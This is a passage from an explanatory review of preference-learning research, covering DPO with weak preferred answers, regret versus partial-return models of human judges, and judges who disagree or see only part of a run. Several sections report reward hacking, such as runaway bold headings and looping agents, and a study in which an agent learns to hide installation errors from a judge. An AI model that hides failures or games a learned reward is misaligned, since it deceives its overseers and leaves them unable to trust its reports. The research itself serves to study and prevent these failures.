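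Better preferred answers increased the student's gains up to roughly the student's own level, and added little beyond it. Pairs whose preferred answers came from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which averages 11.4 points less than the student, still raised the student's score by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the best pairs. No other model on the preferred side was much worse than the student, so there is very little evidence for where this threshold lies.

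Training on preferred answers that are better than the rejected ones does not always improve the student, as two of the 21 sets made it worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers. The rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one set and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. Both preferred and rejected answers became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of answers much better than any the student could write.

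The preferred model in a pair can also be worse in some ways. Qwen-2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen-2.5-1.5B, meaning that trick prompts more often get it to answer harmful requests. The student trained to prefer the larger model's answers became easier to jailbreak too. Its jailbreak resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data.

#### A proof for a simple classifier

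Geng and colleagues also proved that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a basic method for sorting points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it labels a point by the side on which the point falls. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's, and the average training step moves it along

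$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher's direction and $\theta_r$ the worse one's. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, this difference always points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' own errors. In a space with many dimensions these are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors, so at first they do little harm. With a student that is 80% accurate, teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers improve the student.

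The proof guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. With very many dimensions, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, the difference between the teachers outweighs the student's initial knowledge, and its accuracy falls towards 57%, below both teachers. Geng and colleagues note that the training length has a "sweet spot" for this reason. The gains in their language-model experiments were far larger, so the classifier probably explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

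### Three headings against two

One experiment shows most clearly what happens when a model follows a difference without limit. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which they could control exactly. Llama-3.2-3B, when asked to include bold sections, wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
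|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Every response in the fifth row's training data had fewer headings than the model already wrote, and the model went from 5.9 to 81.1. The controls make it clear that the difference between the two sides caused this, since equal numbers did almost nothing and reversed pairs drove the count down. (Supervised fine-tuning on nine headings also overshot its data, so it wasn't a perfect copier either.)

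By the researchers' chosen measure, this is the most successful kind of extrapolation, but it is also a runaway reward. In their printed example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold, which no reader would want. The pairs don't show that there can be too many headings, because nobody compared ten with eighty. They also don't limit the strength of the reward. The judge never preferred two headings to three, so a larger reward per heading always fits the labels better.

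Even a small reward for each heading can greatly increase the number of headings. Suppose the learned reward is $r$ per heading, and the number of headings in the original model's responses follows a Poisson distribution with mean 5.9. The best policy for that reward then has a mean of $5.9\,e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the mean reaches 81 when $r$ is about 2.6. At that value of $r$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers two headings to three is still 7%. Continued training would increase $r$ further.

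Real answers differ in many ways at once, and labels that prefer the larger model's answer are often wrong for a particular pair, so the reward for any one feature usually grows more slowly. Policies optimised hard against a learned reward still tend to fail in this way.

### The case for good preferred data

A month after that paper, Pan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, and that it is unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than those responses. They used the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and they sorted the answers into five grades from best to worst. In one series they always preferred the best answer and varied the rejected one. In the other they always rejected the worst answer and varied the preferred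 one. These are the results with UltraFeedback prompts:

| Preferred | Rejected | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Raising the preferred answers from the low grade to the best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat instructions. Making the rejected answers worse added less than three points. Neither change made much difference on maths.

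In these series the gap changes whenever the preferred answer does, so Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the preferred answers while holding the gap nearly fixed. Better preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 with a gap of about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, and from 21.3 to 28.4 with a gap of about 1.4. When they instead kept the preferred answers identical and swapped only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4. They also report gains of 3 to 4.6 points from widening the gap while holding the quality of the preferred answers "constant", but the preferred answers in that comparison were also somewhat better, so the test with identical answers is more reliable.

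They support this by proving that if a good response never appears in any comparison for a prompt, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. The proof gives each possible response its own adjustable score, which training changes only if that response occurs in the data.

That is how a lookup table behaves, but a language model produces all its responses from shared parameters, so a step that favours one response also changes the probability of others. The heading experiment is a counterexample to the practical reading of the theorem, because responses with 81 headings became typical even though none appeared in the training data. The same mechanism can also make behaviour worse. Razin and colleagues' models became more likely to answer "Yes" after learning to prefer "No" to "Never". The theorem is right that the data contain no direct evidence about missing responses, so whether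 the model moves towards better or worse ones depends on how the network generalises.

#### What the minimiser formula allows

The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the best DPO policy, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p_+/p_-)^{1/\beta}$, can settle part of the dispute, and it doesn't support their ceiling in general. At $\beta = 1$ it rearranges to

$$\frac{\pi(\tau)}{p_+(\tau)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}.$$

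The trained model differs from the preferred data in exactly the same way that the starting model differs from the rejected data. So if the starting model is better than the source of the rejected answers, the trained model will be better than the source of the preferred answers.

To put numbers on this, suppose that all questions are equally hard and that answers are simply right or wrong. Then the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer from the starting model by the odds from the preferred source, and divides by the odds from the rejected source. With a starting model that is right 76% of the time, the results at $\beta = 1$ are:

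| Preferred source | Rejected source | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 75.7% right | 44.4% right | 92.5% right |
| 30% right | 10% right | 92.4% right |
| 95% right | 90% right | 87.0% right |
| 75.7% right | Starting model's own answers | 75.7% right |
| 95% right | Starting model's own answers | 95% right |

The first row uses the GSM8K scores of the two Llama models. The formula predicts that the student will score well above both of them and its own starting point. In the last two rows the student only reproduces the preferred data, which is the case Pan and colleagues mention when they argue for a ceiling. Even there the ceiling depends on $\beta$, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the last row gives 99.1%. The ceiling is firmer when the model in training keeps writing new rejected answers. Pan and colleagues compared this case with supervised fine-tuning on the same best answers, and the win rates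 on AlpacaEval were almost level, at 37.6 and 35.8.

The formula overestimates the gain from poor data. The student reached 81.5% with the Llama pairs, well short of 92.5%. The second row implies that very bad preferred answers are as useful as mediocre ones, but they were less useful in Geng's experiments. The third row predicts a gain from pairs of strong models, but the 72-over-32-billion pairs caused a loss. The formula describes a policy that has seen unlimited pairs for every prompt and can set each response's probability freely, whereas a real student has to generalise to new questions after one or two passes through the data.

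#### What the disagreement comes down to

Geng and colleagues found that the quality gap between paired answers stops mattering once it is big enough. Pan and colleagues measured only a small effect of the gap, as one would expect if even their narrowest gaps were past that point. This would explain much of the conflict, but it is hard to check because the two papers graded answers on different scales. Both found gains from mediocre preferred data. Even training on pairs of low and worst answers doubled the student's win rate on AlpacaEval.

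The studies still differ on whether better preferred answers keep helping once they reach the student's level. Pan and colleagues saw steady improvement, mostly on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of chat responses. The reward model that graded their answers probably scored many of the same qualities as that judge. On GSM8K, the difference between low and best preferred answers was about one point. An average over 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, would hide most of an effect concentrated on that one benchmark.

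The results also agree that imitation is safe only when the preferred data is better than what the learner already produces. Supervised fine-tuning worked about as well as DPO on the best answers that Pan and colleagues could find, but it harmed the student when the answers came from weaker models. Geng and colleagues saw gains from it only when the answers came from models stronger than the student. A learner trained on comparisons can often improve from worse data, as long as the preferred and rejected answers differ in a useful way.

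### Which difference does the student learn?

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before an answer, so two responses can differ in much more than their final answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the gap between generators (how much better one model is than another) from the gap between samples (how much better one response in a pair is than the other).

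The first experiment reproduced the earlier finding with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, as the student. Training on pairs from two small models, with s1-7B's answers preferred to s1-3B's, improved the student's maths about as much as training on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which a program had checked that the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made the student worse, while fine-tuning on the DeepSeek-R1 answers made it better.

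Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and took the preferred ones from better and better models, up to 49 billion parameters. Maths scores barely changed, although all the training problems were mathematical, while scores on science questions and programming rose steadily. They attribute this to the widening gap between preferred and rejected answers. But the preferred answers also improved as the gap widened, so the results don't distinguish their explanation from the one Pan and colleagues would give.

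To test whether the student was learning to get the right answer, Lee and colleagues took answers to 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and paired them in all four combinations of preferred over rejected: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The student scored about 71.1% on maths before training. Right over wrong raised the score most, to 73.0%, and wrong over wrong raised it least, to 71.9%, so even students trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved slightly. On science questions, all four combinations scored between 56.6% and 57.3%, and the two whose rejected answer was wrong did slightly better.

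Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That is possible, but their experiment can't establish it. Training also helped when one model wrote both answers and both were right, although there is no obvious reason why the preferred answer in such a pair should be better reasoned. This suggests that part of the gain came from preference training itself, or from keeping each run's best checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate small differences. The Llama experiments had controls for this. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preferences between a model's own answers and a weaker model's, the average fell by 0.7 points. Nemotron-4B isn't clearly a poor source either, since it beats the 8-billion-parameter student on several of the maths tests, including GSM8K (92.0% against 87.6%).

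Evidence on the quality gap within pairs is more useful in practice. Lee and colleagues had a language model grade each chain of reasoning on five qualities, such as whether it used the facts of the problem correctly and whether each step followed from the last. They then trained student models only on the pairs with the largest differences in grade. On hard maths problems, students trained on 5,000 of these pairs scored within 0.65 points of students trained on the full set of 16,500. Choosing pairs by whether each step followed from the last gave the most consistent results. But 87% of the top thousand pairs by that criterion were also in the top thousand for having a sensible overall plan, so the model's separate grades may reflect one broad quality.

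### Pairs that teach the wrong thing

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, asked whether a student can learn from several pairs of weak source models at once. Their main student was Qwen3-8B, and the source models scored below it on every benchmark reported for both. For each pair, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the student's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They then merged the adapters by aligning and averaging them.

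The best single pair, DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, raised the student's average on four knowledge and reasoning tests from 72.5 to 77.2. The 7-billion-parameter model, which supplied the preferred answers, averages 67.2, ten points below the trained student. Merging three adapters, each trained on one set of pairs, raised the student's average to 79.3. Mixing the same three sets in one training run gave only 74.9, and training on two sets one after the other gave 71.0, below the student's starting score. The changes learned from different pairs evidently differ and can interfere with each other.

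On tasks in which the model has to search for information, Sun and colleagues could see what the directions were. The original student checked the information it found in 57.2% of cases and adapted its search to earlier results in 23.6%. After training on pairs from Search-R1, a family of models built for search, it adapted its search in 88.9% of cases and checked information in only 5.3%. Pairs from the Qwen3 family had the opposite effect, with 14.7% and 75.9%. The student's scores improved in both cases, but it learned whichever habits distinguished the larger model from the smaller one, and it took them much further than before. (For these tasks the training method included a supervised term, because plain DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitation, although supervised fine-tuning alone on the Qwen3 answers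 left the student worse than before.)

The same approach lowered performance with another family of search models, ZeroSearch. Sun and colleagues paired answers from its 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions, again preferring the larger model's, and the student's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several searches, fell by 1.3 points from 28.9. They suspect that the two models differ in more than skill, because each learned from a simulated search engine and the simulations may have set problems of different difficulty. Pairs from SSRL, a method similar to ZeroSearch, also failed to help.

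They also checked how often the larger model's answer was better in the seven source pairs that had worked, by comparing both answers with the gold answer, the reference solution supplied with the question. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of the answer pairs had one answer that matched and one that didn't, so most of the labels based on model size couldn't be checked this way. Among those that could, the label was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on the search tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning, where chance would give 50%.

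A student can still learn from labels this unreliable. Pairs in which the smaller model happens to be right count against the larger one, but the larger model's more frequent successes outweigh them. By the same reasoning, ZeroSearch could do harm without unusual label errors. If the larger model differs most consistently in a habit that doesn't suit the student, the reward will favour that habit. Sun and colleagues advise choosing source pairs carefully, but their evidence against ZeroSearch was the drop in the student's score after training.

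## Do judges compare outcomes or the quality of decisions?

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one option over the other, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which is the sum of rewards in the segment being judged. This makes sense for a complete run, where the sum covers everything that happened. But a clip of one or two seconds stops in the middle of the task, and a judge may care about what is likely to happen next.

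*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a judge who compares partial returns is indifferent between them, but most people would prefer the first.

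### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues propose that judges compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of the action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

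which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment $\tau$ adds up these losses, and the judge tends to prefer the segment with less of it:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau^2) - \mathrm{regret}(\tau^1)\big).$$

When actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

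Regret therefore includes the partial return and the values of the first and last states. If both segments in the example start ten steps from the goal, the starting value is −10. The segment that moves towards the goal has a return of −2 and ends at a value of −8, so its regret is 0. The segment that moves away also has a return of −2 but ends at a value of −12, so its regret is 4. A judge who follows the regret model prefers the segment that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

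The two models also treat luck differently. If a lottery ticket costs more than it pays on average, buying one is a bad decision even when it wins. A judge who compares partial returns prefers the winning clip, while one who compares regret counts the purchase against it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

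The models agree exactly when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the starting value cancels and only the partial returns remain. Two complete answers to a single prompt meet these conditions. The choice of model matters most for clips of robots and games, and for conversations with several turns.

### The evidence for regret

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the judge ranks exactly the optimal segments at the top. Any reward function that reproduces this ranking must therefore agree with the true one about which actions are optimal. The proof requires every possible segment of the given length to appear in the data, including the optimal ones.

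Comparisons by partial return can fail this test in three ways:

- **The judge never errs.** Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is the better decision if the prize is 11 and the worse one if it is 9. In both cases a judge of partial returns ranks winning first, safety second and losing last, so the ranking doesn't reveal which decision is right.
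- **Runs can end at different times.** Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But it turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and an agent that earns a point per step does best by never reaching the goal.
- **Segments contain a single step.** The comparisons then carry no information about the discount factor, which can affect which policy is optimal.

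These proofs concern ideal judges, so Knox and colleagues also collected choices from people. Online workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid through practice rounds. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

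The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well. The regret model's average loss on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. A separate test gives more persuasive evidence about how people chose. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

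With roughly 180 or more of these preferences, the rewards learned by both models always produced a near-optimal policy, though the regret model's average return was nearly always higher. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Knox and colleagues collected part of the data solely to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a policy that moved at random when that data was left out. They also ran simulations on 100 random delivery grids, where each model learned from a simulated judge whose preferences followed that model. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every data set size.

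This result comes from one small game in which people had learned the value of every event, but other researchers have acted on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return when simulating human labels and compares full trajectories instead, which makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a DPO-like method with negative regret as the score, arguing that people judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

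### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most algorithms still assume that judges compare partial returns. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what such an algorithm learns if the judges go by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the difference between the sums through the logistic function, so the algorithm fits the same numbers either way. If the judges go by regret, those numbers are estimates of the optimal advantage, but the algorithm treats them as rewards.

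Surprisingly, an agent trained on the exact optimal advantage as its reward still learns an optimal policy. The proof has three steps:

1. In every state the best action earns 0 and no action earns more, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
2. An agent that always takes a best action collects exactly 0. The highest return available from any state is therefore 0.
3. Every next state is then worth the same, so the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. The actions with the highest immediate reward are those with an advantage of 0, and these are the actions that were optimal under the true reward.

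The agent doesn't have to plan ahead, because each score already includes the later consequences of the action. In simulations, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

In practice the best action in a state rarely scores exactly 0, partly because comparisons between segments of equal length determine the scores only up to an added constant. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, and these scores fit the preferences equally well. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 point together, so an agent can earn more by walking back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

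Knox and colleagues looked at loops, segments that start and end in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total score, the agent will never finish, and if every loop has a negative total, it will always try to finish. Either can be a mistake, because the best policy is to finish in some tasks and to carry on indefinitely in others. The researchers compared an agent trained on the learned scores as rewards with one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to the scores cannot affect the second agent. The two differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of these, the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two both agents were near-optimal.

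The proposed fix is to let segments continue after the task has ended, with the agent staying in a final state and earning 0 at every further step. A segment in which the task ends early then contains steps with a fixed score of 0, so a constant added to all the other steps no longer cancels out. On 30 grids this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents trained on the learned scores performed poorly without the extra steps and better with them.

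Subtracting each state's best score from all its scores would be more direct, and in tests on 90 grids it removed the difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if the judges were comparing partial returns. They also warn that the extra steps leave an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) states that maximising the learned reward still gives an equivalent optimal policy even though the reward only approximates the advantage, but the proof covers only the exact advantage.

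Most of this trouble does not arise with language models. Developers usually treat each reply as a one-step task and train the model to maximise the reply's score, ignoring later turns in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the judge has already allowed for the later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy.

### Good decisions in bad positions

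A preferred segment is different evidence about expert behaviour if judges compare regret rather than partial return. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet, so the clip has the higher partial return. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. This clip has the lower regret, and judges would usually prefer it.

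The driver in the second clip may have done what an expert would do from that position, but an expert would rarely have got into it. A learner that copies the action taken in each state can use this clip safely, but one that matches how often an expert visits each state will treat driving at walls as common expert behaviour. Many imitation methods match states in this way, so flawless decisions in the preferred data aren't enough for them.

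A win still shows only that a segment is probably better than the one it was compared with, since a segment with a regret of 4 usually beats one with a regret of 6. Unlike partial return, regret has an absolute zero, so a perfectly fitted regret model could identify segments that contain only expert decisions, provided the data include some. If they don't, an algorithm that requires the best action in every state to score 0 may give that score to the best action in the data for that state.

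The regret model also assumes that the judge, rather than the actor, is an expert. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, much as imitation learning requires people to produce it. The regret model still did better in the delivery game, which they designed so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find.

### Judges' beliefs about what comes next

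A judge has to guess what will happen after a segment ends, and the guess may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make the guess an explicit part of the model. Their judge compares bootstrapped returns,

$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. Regret subtracts the value of the starting state and assumes that all the values are correct.

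When two segments start in the same state and the judge's estimates are right, the two models give the same answer. When the segments start in different places, the answers can be opposite. Here are two clips from the task that costs 1 point per step:

| Score the judge uses | Clip 1: starts 10 steps from the goal, moves 2 closer | Clip 2: starts 3 steps from the goal, moves 2 away | Probability of preferring clip 1 |
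|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −7 | 5% |

The third judge prefers the agent that walks the wrong way because it still ends closer to the goal. If people judge like this, a preferred segment may contain only bad decisions. The correlation in the delivery data doesn't rule this out, because it combines the values of the first and last states in one number. Showing judges pairs of segments that start in the same state would avoid the problem.

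A judge's wrong beliefs cause a different kind of error. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left into a dead end. An algorithm that assumes the judge compares regret, and is given the true layout, can fit this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. An algorithm that assumes the judge compares bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to the judge's estimate $V$ and still learn that the goal is the treasure.

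Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations recover the judge's true goals from unlimited comparisons:

| How the judge compares | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

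The two rows for regret also assume that the algorithm knows how the environment works. Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three because it includes partial return as the special case $V = 0$. It still fails if the judge compares regret and has wrong beliefs.

The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated judges, who had the same goal but disagreed about whether the grid wraps around. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was slower when the judge's estimates of future reward were large compared with the rewards in the clip, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancel.

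Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) later showed, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, that mistaking value for reward can do far more damage than Knox and colleagues found. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that judges compare the bootstrapped returns of single steps from the same starting state. With enough comparisons, the learned reward for each state equals its value, meaning how promising the state is.

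The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. To reach a goal, where it earns $M$, it must pass through an intermediate state, where it earns −1. After the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose $M = 20$ and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. The best policy then averages about 0.19 per step. The learned reward, relative to the common state, is about 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. An agent trained on it stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

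The optimal advantage doesn't have this flaw because it subtracts the value of the current state, so staying in a promising place counts as a loss compared with moving on to the goal. A reward that depends only on the state can't make that distinction. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

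*SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret. It assumes the judge considers what will happen next under the policy that produced the clip, without needing to know what an optimal policy would do. This requirement is weaker than regret's, and perhaps more realistic for a judge who has just watched a robot perform badly.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges may also misread the clip itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only some of an agent's behaviour. In its main example, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log, but the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed and the agent hid the error.

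Suppose that skipping the package is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because hidden errors are harder to fix. A judge who sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log at −0.6. This judge will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one about 99% of the time, although the hidden failure is worse. The run labelled as preferred will then usually be the one that hides an error, which no competent expert would do. An algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything will learn to reward hiding errors.

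Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which each state always looks the same to the judge. The learned reward measures how good a run looks. If the best policies for that reward differ from the truly best ones, they show at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes the judge overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would.
- **Overjustification:** the policy gives up some real performance so that the judge underestimates it less. In a second example, the agent prints long logs that the judge doesn't want, to prove that it installed a package.

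The same faults affect DPO, because it fits the same judgements.

Telling the algorithm what the judge saw and believed helps only partly. In four small tests with simulated judges, an algorithm with this information found the best policy in three, while the standard algorithm found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In two of the four tests, even unlimited comparisons would leave several reward functions possible. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices can't be used to work out how much that difference matters.

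*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the judge saw, so that it can't link a high score to details the judge never noticed. The reward model may later generalise to complete records, but so far this is only a theoretical possibility. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out the opposite problem. If a system can't see a user's goals or mood, a reward based only on the visible text may be unable to represent what the user wants.

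### Judges who disagree

Most preference data sets combine the choices of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions.

When pairs are chosen uniformly at random, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to preference comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its win rate when the sampling policy produces every option equally often.

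In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose that 80% of users find information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students, mildly annoying (−1), while the other 20% find it very valuable (+20). Mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 3.2, but the answer that omits them wins 80% of comparisons. The learned reward will therefore favour omitting them, though a good adviser would probably mention them.

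If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned order usually matches the order of average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how strongly a judge prefers one option to another. Borda count also gives judges an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

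They tested this on HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with judges on helpfulness |
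|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The cautious version uses a score near the bottom of that range, so a response that some judges would like and others would strongly reject scores poorly. Although the model had no record of which instructions each judge had followed, this version halved the rate of harmful choices and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

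The standard model trained on both parts did worse on harmlessness than the model trained only on harmlessness, and worse on helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness. The judgements in each part may be good by that part's standard. But when the parts are combined without labels, the preferred responses don't come from any single expert, because a response that wins for its helpfulness in one pair might lose for its harmfulness in another.

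## What goes wrong if every trajectory is assumed to come from the optimal policy?

If judges compare regret, their choices contain information about which actions are best, so an algorithm can learn a policy from them without first learning a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) built a method on this idea. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) objected that the method treats every trajectory as if the optimal policy had produced it, even when a poor policy did. The dispute is about how to score an action when the agent that took it goes on to make mistakes.

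### A policy instead of a reward

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the optimal policy gives each action the probability $\exp(A^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The optimal advantage is therefore the log of the optimal policy on a different scale. Hejna and colleagues replace the advantage in the regret model with the log-probability of the action under $\pi_\theta$, the policy they are training. A segment's score is

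$$S(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and training minimises the usual loss, $-\log\sigma\big(S(\tau^+) - S(\tau^-)\big)$.

In the earlier task with a cost of 1 per step, a judge who compared regret preferred two steps towards the goal to two steps away 98% of the time. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, there is no discounting, and the policy steps towards the goal with the same probability $p$ in every state. CPL then predicts this preference with probability $p^2/(p^2 + (1-p)^2)$, which equals 98% when $p$ is 0.88. Training therefore settles on a policy that steps towards the goal 88% of the time, without using a reward function at any stage.

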